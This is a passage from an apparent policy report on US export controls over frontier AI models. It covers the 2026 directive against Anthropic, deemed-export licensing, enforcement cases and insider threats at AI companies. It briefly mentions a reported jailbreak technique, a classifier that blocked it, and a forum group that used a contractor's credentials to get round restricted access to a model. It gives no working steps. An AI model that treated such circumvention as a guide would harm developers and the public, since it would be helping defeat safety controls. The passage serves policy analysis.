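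Some observers suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Sacks denied any connection. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals panel later sided with the Pentagon in a narrower case. These disputes make the suspicion understandable, but they concerned military procurement and are not evidence of why Lutnick wrote the June letter.

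A nationality rule fits some of these explanations better than others. It fits concern about a jailbreak poorly, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. It fits suspected Chinese access better, but a group that had already evaded Anthropic's ban on use from China might well evade a nationality check with a false identity. If officials mainly wanted time to secure their own systems, the complete shutdown helped them more than a working nationality rule would have.

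How the dispute ended also suggests that the safeguards mattered most. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask the main model to do. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick then lifted the controls, writing that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide without announcing any nationality checks.

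### Little evidence about stolen weights

The dispute was about people using the models. Neither the Amazon report nor the suspicion about China involved a copy of the weights, although Albergotti noted that China could try to copy the model through distillation. Switching off a service for customers does not change who has administrator rights over the stored weights, so anyone with those rights could have copied them as easily on 13 June as on 11 June, unless Anthropic also restricted its administrators.

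The order covered foreign employees, and a licence requirement on "the models" presumably extended to their weights. The restriction on employees was the part of the episode most relevant to theft, since it could have shown whether a laboratory can remove its foreign engineers from sensitive systems overnight and still run and protect those systems. Anthropic said the order applied to these employees, but it did not say how many lost access, what work stopped or whether any of them had been able to read the weights.

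Better records would not have helped much, because the period was so short. Suppose serious attempts to steal a company's weights happen once a year on average, at random times. About 95 percent of 18-day periods would then pass without an attempt, whatever the rules on nationality. Even at one attempt a month, more than half would pass without one. The lack of a reported theft in June is therefore almost no evidence that the rule worked, and even a theft would have been weak evidence that it had failed.

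### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick could require a licence for customers' access only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown calls this position novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law firm found two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

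There are several arguments against the department's position. BIS's own advisory opinions on remote use, which are still on its website, conflict with it. The EAR's definition of technology requires a related item, and Lutnick did not name one. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but his order applied equally to Canadians. Just Security adds that Commerce normally uses is-informed letters for dealings with specific counterparties, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment.

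Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that Congress would hardly need to give BIS power over remote access if the agency already had it. This argument is weaker than the others because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency may already hold.

In the government's favor, section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS did not need an entry for AI models on the control list. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. It also suggests a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was trying to control dangerous outputs rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. Controlled technical information in a model's answers fits the existing definitions more easily than access to the model itself does.

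Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence only for an export, reexport or transfer, and does not let it change what counts as one. If querying a model is not an export, the licence requirement never applied to ordinary customers. Anthropic could then have complied by keeping the weights in the United States and away from foreign staff, while leaving the service running. With 90 minutes to respond and criminal penalties possible, Anthropic had little reason to test that reading.

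Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process legally required before identifying an emerging technology. They also asked what would have to happen before he lifted the requirement. Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not need one. He added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for new models set out in the president's 2 June executive order.

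Mayer Brown describes a more public alternative. BIS could place models in 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified, and publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know in advance whether a new model was likely to need a licence.

The courts could have settled the question in only one case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Legion LegalTech sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to set the directive aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and had breached the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The company also sought a preliminary injunction.

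Legion's lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether using a model is an export. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he announced that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports or deemed exports of the two models, which implies that it had needed one before.

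## Deemed-export enforcement: licences, penalties and audits

Long before the June letter, American employers needed permission to show controlled technology to some of their own staff. Just Security points out that defence contractors, chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have worked under this deemed-export rule for decades. It therefore provides the longest record of a control based on who has access to technology rather than where the technology is. That record is good evidence that a government can license individual engineers, but officials have seldom checked whether licensing keeps technology out of foreign hands.

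### One application for each person

A company needs a deemed-export licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's home country. It may therefore need a licence to show a design to a Chinese engineer but not to a French one. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain, whom BIS treats as British even when she works in the United States. The agency looks at a person's family, professional, financial and employment ties only in uncertain cases.

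The deemed-export rule includes a limited test of who employs the person receiving the technology. BIS does not regulate hiring, so an American company may employ an Indian engineer who once worked for an organisation on the Entity List, the department's list of restricted foreign parties. The company needs a licence only to release technology to him that is controlled for India. But if he is on sabbatical from that organisation, the company needs a licence to release any technology subject to the EAR, because BIS treats a release to him as a release to his employer.

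BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require a separate application for each person, and BIS returns any that name more than one. The company sends copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorisation, a technology control plan, and a letter describing the technology and how the employee will use it. "For research purposes" is too vague. The letter must also give the exact address where the release will happen, which ties the licence to a place as well as a person.

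The employee's résumé must list her place of birth, all citizenships, education, jobs, publications and any military service, and explain any gaps. BIS uses it to assess the risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users. BIS's policy is to approve the application if that risk is acceptable and the company agrees to the conditions.

Under the standard conditions, the company reports once a year on the employee's immigration and employment status. The employee certifies in writing that she will not pass the technology on without first getting any authorisation the EAR require. The licence lasts only while she has a valid visa and work authorisation. The licence requirement ends if she gets a green card, even though her knowledge of the technology has not changed.

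While a licence application is pending, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work, Just Security notes. She can do anything else in the meantime, including work on published research or on technology that needs no licence for her country. An employer that sponsors an H-1B visa for a skilled worker must consider licensing even earlier, before it files the petition. Upadhyay (2026) explains in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that the employer must certify on the petition either that no licence is needed or that it will obtain one before giving the worker access.

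### How many licences, and how long they take

The latest deemed-export statistics on BIS's licensing page cover 2018 to 2022. In 2021 the agency approved 281 deemed-export licences for people from China, 182 for people from Iran and 99 for people from India. No other country had more than 32, and the ten countries with the most approvals accounted for 687 in total.

The closest figures on licensing outcomes cover licences of every kind, most of them for goods. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* records 37,943 applications, of which the agency approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent without action and denied 2 percent. Shepardson reported for Reuters that in fiscal 2022 the government approved 69.9 percent of applications involving China, and that these took about 77 days on average, compared with 40 for all applications.

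High approval rates do not mean that BIS reviews applications leniently. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from Georgetown University's CSET, explains that companies rarely spend time and money on an application they expect to lose. The effect could be stronger for licences covering employees, because a company can give the job to someone who needs no licence, and the statistics don't include that decision.

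The average wait for a licence was 38 days in fiscal 2023. It rose to 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, which calls this expeditious because the statutory benchmark is 90 days. Chip companies waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, even for exports to allies, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, write that processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years. None of these averages separates out deemed exports.

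Under proposals to license access to weights person by person, a laboratory with 300 foreign researchers who each needed a licence would file more than 40% as many applications as BIS approved for the ten largest countries in 2021. At the 2025 average processing time, each researcher would wait two months to start the work, a long time when developers release new models every few months.

Licences also go out of date. In 2003 BIS reported that about 30 percent of deemed-export applications were for renewals or upgrades. Employees were waiting longer for green cards than the standard two-year licence lasted, and companies' technology had moved beyond what the licences covered. A licence that described one generation of models would probably stop covering a company's newest models within a year.

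### The technology control plan

A technology control plan is the part of the application closest to ordinary security work. BIS looks for six elements:

- management commitment to export compliance
- a physical security plan
- an information security plan
- procedures for screening personnel
- a training and awareness programme
- a self-evaluation programme

The plan must show how the company will keep the licensed technology from foreign employees who are not authorised to see it. BIS says it conducts the whole review because people disclose know-how most effectively by working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor. That reasoning applies more to an AI laboratory's research methods than to its weights, which nobody can pass on in conversation.

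BIS's questions and answers set no technical minimum for the plan's six elements. A company could satisfy the information security element with folder permissions that any administrator can override, although a strict reading could require a second person to approve every copy. How strict the plan is in practice therefore depends largely on whether anyone inspects it after BIS has issued the licence.

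### Five cases

Few prosecutions or settlements concern only a release to a foreign employee inside the United States. Of the five below, only the Intevac case does, but the others show how technology got out.

| Case | Date | Penalty | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Reece Roth, University of Tennessee | Convicted 2008, sentenced 2009 | Four years in prison | The university's export-control officer raised concerns |
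| Intevac | 2014 | $115,000 | The company disclosed it |
| Boeing | February 2024 | $51 million | The company disclosed it |
| Yuksel Senbol | Sentenced October 2024 | 15 months in prison | Federal investigation |
| Cadence Design Systems | July 2025 | $95.3 million to BIS, plus a criminal fine | Federal investigation |

Roth was an emeritus professor who worked on plasma devices for Air Force drones. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted technical data and took some of the data to China. The university's export-control officer had warned him that the work was restricted, which helped prosecutors prove he acted wilfully. The case fell under the Arms Export Control Act, which the ITAR implements.

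Intevac, a California equipment maker, let a Russian employee see controlled manufacturing technology. When it realised that it needed a licence, it applied for one but did not cut off his access while BIS considered the application. Of the five cases, this one is the most purely about deemed exports, and it drew the smallest penalty.

Clifford Chance's *Sky High Penalty* (2024) explains that the Boeing settlement covers 199 alleged violations, which the company neither admitted nor denied. Between 2013 and 2017, three Chinese employees at Boeing facilities in China downloaded technical data on systems including the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and a cruise missile. According to IET's *US State Department fines Boeing $51m for leaking defence tech in China*, employees and contractors at Boeing sites in other countries, including Russia, made another 80 downloads over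 five years. The State Department (2024) said that Boeing had voluntarily disclosed all the alleged violations, that most predated 2020 and that the company had since improved its compliance programme.

The downloads in China were technically ordinary exports, because the data left the country. But the employees used working accounts on a company system to download files that the law barred them from having. Boeing could have stopped them by correctly restricting who could open each file, but not by restricting where it kept its servers.

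Senbol's case involved a control based on location. BIS summarises it as the release of Air Force technical data to a foreign national, alongside fraud and money laundering. According to the Justice Department, the military drawings were accessible only from computers inside the United States. Senbol let a conspirator control her computer remotely, so a person the military had not approved could read the drawings even though the computer met the location rule. Remote administration of a server holding model weights could likewise give an unapproved person access while the server stays in a permitted location.

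Cadence sold chip-design hardware, software and technology worth $45.3 million to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List and used an alias. BIS concluded that Cadence knew or had reason to know that violations would occur. The case depended on the customer's true identity, which checking employees' passports or server locations would not have revealed. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes a 2023 case against a 3D printing company that also concerned restricted material sent abroad, including aerospace technology to China and design documents to Germany. The combined penalties in that case exceeded $25 million.

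The gap between Intevac's fine and Cadence's partly reflects how the law sets penalties. The maximum civil penalty per violation under the EAR is a fixed sum, now about $374,000, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Cadence's transactions had a price, but showing a drawing to an employee has none, and BIS accepts a nominal value of one dollar on deemed-export applications. If officials valued a release of model weights in the same way, the maximum would be the fixed sum, about half a percent of the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4. Wilful violations can still bring up to 20 years in prison.

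There seem to be few recent cases like Intevac's, which involved releasing technology to a foreign employee at an American workplace. Most of the 53 administrative enforcement actions that BIS completed in fiscal 2025 concern airlines that flew American-made aircraft to Russia, people convicted of smuggling guns, and shipments to Russian or restricted Chinese buyers.

### What auditors found

Auditors have criticised the oversight of deemed exports for more than 20 years. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Commerce Department monitor whether companies and universities obeyed the security conditions in their deemed-export licences. In 2011 GAO found that the department still had no programme to do so. In 2022 it reported that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not fully assessed the risk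 of unauthorised releases at universities.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023) recounts this history. A senior BIS official told the office that BIS had carried out all but one of the recommendations from 2002 and 2022. The office did not verify the official's claim.

In 2007 the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts appointed by the Commerce Department, recommended replacing the deemed-export rule. It wanted stronger protection for a much shorter list of technologies, and it wanted officials to consider a person's birthplace, past residence and conduct as well as their latest citizenship. BIS kept the citizenship test, so acquiring a new citizenship can still change whether a licence is required.

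The inspector general's 2023 alert concerned an exemption directly relevant to AI. When BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement. That rule therefore did not require an American chip company to get a licence before showing the newly controlled technology to a Chinese employee in California. BIS and the other agencies involved had concluded that the benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk of unlawful transfers by Chinese employees. They also feared that licensing would damage American companies' technological lead.

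BIS made a similar choice in January 2025, when it excluded releases to certain employees from its control on model weights. This was the second time in under three years that the agency responsible for deemed exports had decided not to apply its licensing system fully to the most advanced computing technology. Supporters of nationality-based controls on laboratories need to explain why that judgement was wrong, or what has changed since.

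A licensing exemption did not make it legal for an employee to send the technology to China. BIS told the inspector general that it relied partly on companies to track foreign employees' access, and that companies had good reason to do this because a leak could ruin them or lead to prosecution. The inspector general replied in *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk* (2024) that BIS had no programme to assess whether the companies' internal controls worked.

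The public comments BIS had gathered supported the exemption, but BIS had not asked for views on a plan to reduce the risk. It eventually accepted the recommendation to take proactive steps and promised more outreach to companies. Outreach can help companies understand the rules, but BIS would not learn from it whether a particular company's access list is correct.

The 2024 audit's findings on the licensing process were more favourable. The auditors sampled 76 of 17,801 approved applications for exports to China and found none that officers had approved contrary to the regulations. They did not set out to learn what the recipients later did with the technology. Licence conditions may also be less dependable than they appear, because officials at other agencies told GAO in 2025 that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS said those conditions were redundant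 or inconsistent with its standard provisions.

Enforcement based on place has weaknesses too. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) was partly intended to determine whether BIS carried out such checks in China. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that the audit found regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports ended up.

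Still, an official who visits a data centre can count the machines but can't establish what an engineer remembers. Access to files is harder to check than machines but easier than memory. An inspector could compare a company's access list with its logs, but BIS would need people to do it. Its enforcement agents already had an average of 26 cases and 19 further leads each, according to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

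### Self-disclosure and the releases nobody sees

Boeing's 199 violations are on record because Boeing looked for them and reported them. Suppose two companies have the same lax permissions, but only one logs every download. That company finds 80 improper downloads and reports them to the government, while the other finds none and keeps a clean record. Comparing their penalties would wrongly suggest that the company without logs is safer.

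Government policy adds to this bias. Regulators generally treat voluntary disclosure as a reason for leniency, and in fiscal 2023 BIS said it would count a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation against a company. Both policies are sensible, but they work best on large firms with compliance departments. They do little about a small supplier that does not know it has broken the rules, or an employee who casually explains a technique to a colleague.

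The cases are also a poor measure of espionage. A company commits a deemed-export violation when it releases technology without a required licence, whether or not the employee misuses it. A spy with a green card or a valid licence can read the files without causing a violation, and breaks export law only by passing them on. A rise in cases could mean worse security, better logging or more disclosure. The small number of cases like Intevac's is therefore weak evidence either that the rule works or that companies are ignoring it.

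### When the model's answer is the controlled technology

A model can produce new technical information on request, unlike the drawings, code and know-how in all these cases, which already existed. Just Security argues that existing law covers a model's answers because the regulations define technology and technical data by their content, regardless of who or what wrote them. If an internal model gave a foreign researcher a controlled design for a radar component, the company could have made a deemed export even though the design had never existed as a file. The risk is highest with unreleased models that lack safeguards and in evaluations that try to elicit information about weapons.

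Under this argument, the exporter is usually the developer, because it runs the model and decides who may use it. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government does not have to prove intent. The developer could therefore be responsible even if a user tricked the model with a jailbreak.

Published information is outside the EAR, and models learn largely from public material. Just Security argues that a model's answers can still be controlled, because a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and because a private answer to one user is not itself a publication. The first reason is stronger, since an answer that only repeats a public web page is still public information.

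The Law Reform Institute's tests, described earlier, offer some support. An expert who had previously done ITAR classification work for the State Department helped assess the answers, and the testers used no jailbreaks. But nobody built the items to check whether the information was correct, so the tests show only that models can produce material that probably qualifies as controlled, not that the designs would work.

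If the argument is right, companies have to change what they log. An ordinary access log records which drawing an engineer opened and when, so a lawyer can check whether that drawing was controlled. The equivalent log for a model would show only that the engineer used it, which she does routinely. Just Security therefore recommends logging the inputs and outputs of internal models. To decide whether an answer was a deemed export, the company would also need to know who received it and that person's immigration status at the time.

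Such logs would collect any controlled answers in one place, so the company would have to restrict who could read them, even among its own reviewers. Deciding whether one piece of technical information is controlled can take an expert hours, so the company could not check every exchange. It would probably have to concentrate on a few subjects, such as weapons evaluations, and keep the rest of the logs in case something went wrong.

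Logs of prompts and answers would also fail to reveal theft of the weights, because an administrator can copy the file without querying the model. To detect this, the company needs records of who read the storage, who used the decryption keys and how much data left the system. A company that designs its control plan only around deemed exports could monitor thousands of researchers' conversations and still overlook the few people able to take the whole model.

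## Insider cases at AI and technology companies

No publicly known insider case involves the theft of a frontier model's weights. The known insiders at AI and technology companies sought documents, conversations, salaries or the use of a model. Their cases still show how people misuse access and whether the servers' location mattered. The OpenAI and xAI entries in the table are allegations that no court has yet decided.

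| Case | Access | Taken or sought | Unnoticed for | Exposed by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Engineer's account, partly remote | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and software | About 19 months | A later upload, then old logs | Just under a year in prison; appealing |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | On site, in a room he was not allowed to use | Recordings of executives' meetings | Two days for one device, apparently longer for earlier recordings | Staff found the device | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in January |
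| Xuechen Li, xAI | Engineer's account | Files about the Grok chatbot | Weeks | Security logs | Civil suit |
| North Korean IT workers | Remote jobs under false identities | Salaries, sometimes data | Up to three years | Federal investigations | Accomplices in prison |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Contractor's credentials, remote | Use of the model | About two weeks | Bloomberg's reporting | Anthropic investigated |

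### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding's case is the best documented of the five because it went to trial. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that made graphics chips more efficient for machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he copied more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023. They covered the chips, networking hardware and software of Google's AI supercomputers, including chips and a network card outside his speciality. The pages would have helped someone build the machines that train a model, but they did not contain a model.

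A Justice Department official said that Ding had abused his "privileged access", but nothing in the department's description of the case suggests that he had administrator rights. He was an engineer whose account gave him access to many documents.

Ding uploaded the files to his personal account on Google's cloud service and did not download them to his computer until December 2023. The stolen copies may therefore have stayed in Google's data centres for more than seven months. He stole them by moving them from an account the company controlled to one it did not, which would not have broken a rule about server location.

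While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to the March 2024 indictment, Google questioned him in December 2023 about a further upload, made from China, and he said he wanted a record of his work. Google searched its older logs only after it learned later that month that he had presented himself as a company's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. By then, the evidence of the first uploads was about 19 months old.

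The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China, so the entry records placed him in California. A check on a person's location can easily fail when a colleague helps.

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

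Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. Ding's lawyers had argued at trial that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble."

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

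Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The department can impose sanctions without persuading a jury, so they do not revive the espionage charges.

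The acquittal limits what the case can prove about Beijing's involvement. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding was interested in Chinese state support, including his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai. But the remaining convictions are for stealing his employer's secrets, and his business plans are enough to explain the theft without any direction from Beijing.

### The recording device at OpenAI

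The alleged target in the OpenAI case was conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned that a company's techniques can leak through conversation even when its weights are secure. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, on a product team according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

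Alfozan had no authority to use the room or attend meetings there. According to the complaint, the room had no security camera, but other cameras showed him nearby almost a dozen times in September (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI alleges that the camera filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. Staff found a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

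Tucker reports that OpenAI said it had so far seen no sign that Alfozan had improperly opened or copied weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI said this within days of the arrest, while the investigation was ongoing, and it has an interest in reassuring customers. Still, neither the complaint nor prosecutors' later allegations, as reported, contradict the company's statement.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is due to begin in January, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese-language report based on CNBC's coverage.

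Most of what the public knows about Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia comes from the argument over his bail. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege a Saudi military official bought the tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country in October. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse initially ordered Alfozan held, citing those tickets and a Saudi government offer to pay a "possibly limitless" share of his bail.

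The defence then asked for his release, arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and none for the speculation that he was an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Alfozan pays half and three old friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government.

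The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release. They say investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings he did not attend and AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Many of the discussions "may contain trade secrets". Prosecutors also allege that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family about the kingdom's AI plans. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that the court scheduled a hearing on the request for 3 December.

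If the account of the recordings is right, the recording went unnoticed for far longer than the two days between installation and discovery, because one device could hardly have captured dozens of meetings in that time. The recordings would also show that OpenAI's restrictions on the room had little effect in practice. Prosecutors have so far offered Alfozan's contacts as evidence of what he meant to do with the recordings, but have not offered proof that he sent one to anyone.

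### Xuechen Li and xAI

Some alleged thefts involve no foreign government. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former researcher Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. According to the complaint, he copied the files in July, after accepting the new job, and xAI found out in August from its security software logs. Google took much longer to discover Ding's uploads, although both companies relied on records made at the time of the copying.

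xAI also sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time with prejudice, which means xAI cannot refile it. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* explains that Lin regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring.

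Her rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and do not decide whether Li took the files. xAI's alleged loss would be much the same whether the files went to San Francisco or Shanghai, but export controls would normally apply only if they went to Shanghai.

### North Korean workers under American names

North Korea's remote IT worker schemes are the clearest case of insiders whose employers do not know their real identities. The workers use stolen or borrowed American identities to get remote jobs and send their wages to the regime. Accomplices in the United States keep the employers' laptops in their homes, so each worker appears to log in from an American address.

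The Justice Department publishes figures for individual prosecutions, but they overlap too much to be added together. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had hosted laptops, to eight and a half years in prison. Her operation ran for three years, placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In November 2025 the department announced guilty pleas from five people whose schemes had affected more than 136 companies.

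Most of these workers seem to have wanted the salary, but an employee's account also gives them access to company files. The department said in June 2025 that one worker had accessed files, including ITAR-controlled data, at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. As in Senbol's case, the person was using a computer in the United States from abroad.

American sanctions already prohibited companies from employing these workers. The employers broke the rule unknowingly because the documents they checked belonged to real Americans. A company would be better protected against false identities if it met new employees in person before giving them laptops. Such a rule concerns the worker's location rather than the server's. Microsoft's engineers in China are a different problem, since Microsoft knew where they were.

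### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier model that some Glasswing partners kept during the June shutdown. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) also reports that a member's job with a contractor helped the group gain access.

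Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly for about two weeks, though not for cybersecurity work. Its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems, The Next Web reported on 22 April. Anthropic may have learned of the access from journalists, since it referred to "a report", but its own monitoring could have found it separately.

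The group could ask the model questions, which is much less than an administrator can do, and nobody has alleged that it copied the weights. But Anthropic had limited Mythos to a few vetted organisations because it considered the model dangerous, and a hobbyist forum got around that restriction on the first day. Albergotti's later report of suspected China-linked access to Mythos did not identify the group involved, so it is unclear whether the two incidents were related.

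### Which rules would have stopped them

The next table gives a judgement of whether each of three kinds of rule, on its own, would have prevented the five cases. The entries for the OpenAI and xAI cases apply only if the allegations are true.

| Case | Servers only in approved places | Limits by nationality | Narrower access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | No | Yes, unless he was a permanent resident | Would have reduced the loss |
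| Alfozan | No | Only if the limits covered Saudis | Yes, if OpenAI had enforced it at the door |
| Li | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| North Korean workers | No | No, existing limits failed | Would have reduced the loss |
| Mythos Preview | No | Unclear | Probably |

A rule on server location would have stopped none of the five cases. This is partly because the list covers only insiders, who already have access wherever the servers are. Location rules best address risks such as a foreign government seizing a data centre, which would not appear on such a list. The cases therefore provide no evidence about seizures, but they are strong evidence that location rules do little about employees and contractors.

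Nationality limits failed against the North Korean workers but might have stopped Ding and Alfozan, depending on how officials wrote the rules. Whether they would have stopped Li and the Mythos group depends on those people's citizenship and immigration status. Reuters describes Ding as a Chinese national, but a green card would have exempted him from the deemed-export rule. The advanced-chip controls would not have required a licence for him in any case, because BIS exempted deemed exports from them in October 2022, about halfway through his uploads. Alfozan would have passed a test limited to arms-embargoed countries or to the Justice Department's six countries of concern, since Saudi Arabia is on neither list. Only a rule against foreign employees in general would have stopped him, and these companies depend heavily on foreign employees.

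A case from outside the AI industry shows the opposite error. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Southern California company, transferred more than 3,600 files and pleaded guilty to stealing technology for detecting missile launches and protecting fighter aircraft. He received 46 months in prison, about four times Ding's sentence, according to the Department of Justice. Because Gong is a citizen of both the United States and China, American export law treats him as a US person, and his employer would not have needed a licence to show him the files.

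Narrower access would probably have prevented two cases and limited the damage in two more. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that the alleged recordings led researchers to call for tighter controls on what employees can reach. In Alfozan's case, though, OpenAI had already decided that he should not be in the room. It needed a lock or a camera to enforce that decision more than it needed a stricter policy. Anthropic's vendor needed to make sure that a contractor's credentials worked only for that contractor.

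The Ding and Li cases offer weaker support for access rules. Both engineers needed a good deal of confidential material to do their jobs, so their employers might have lost much of what they took, or are accused of taking, even with access cut to the minimum. Google could have kept Ding away from documents on the network card, but hardly from everything about graphics chips.

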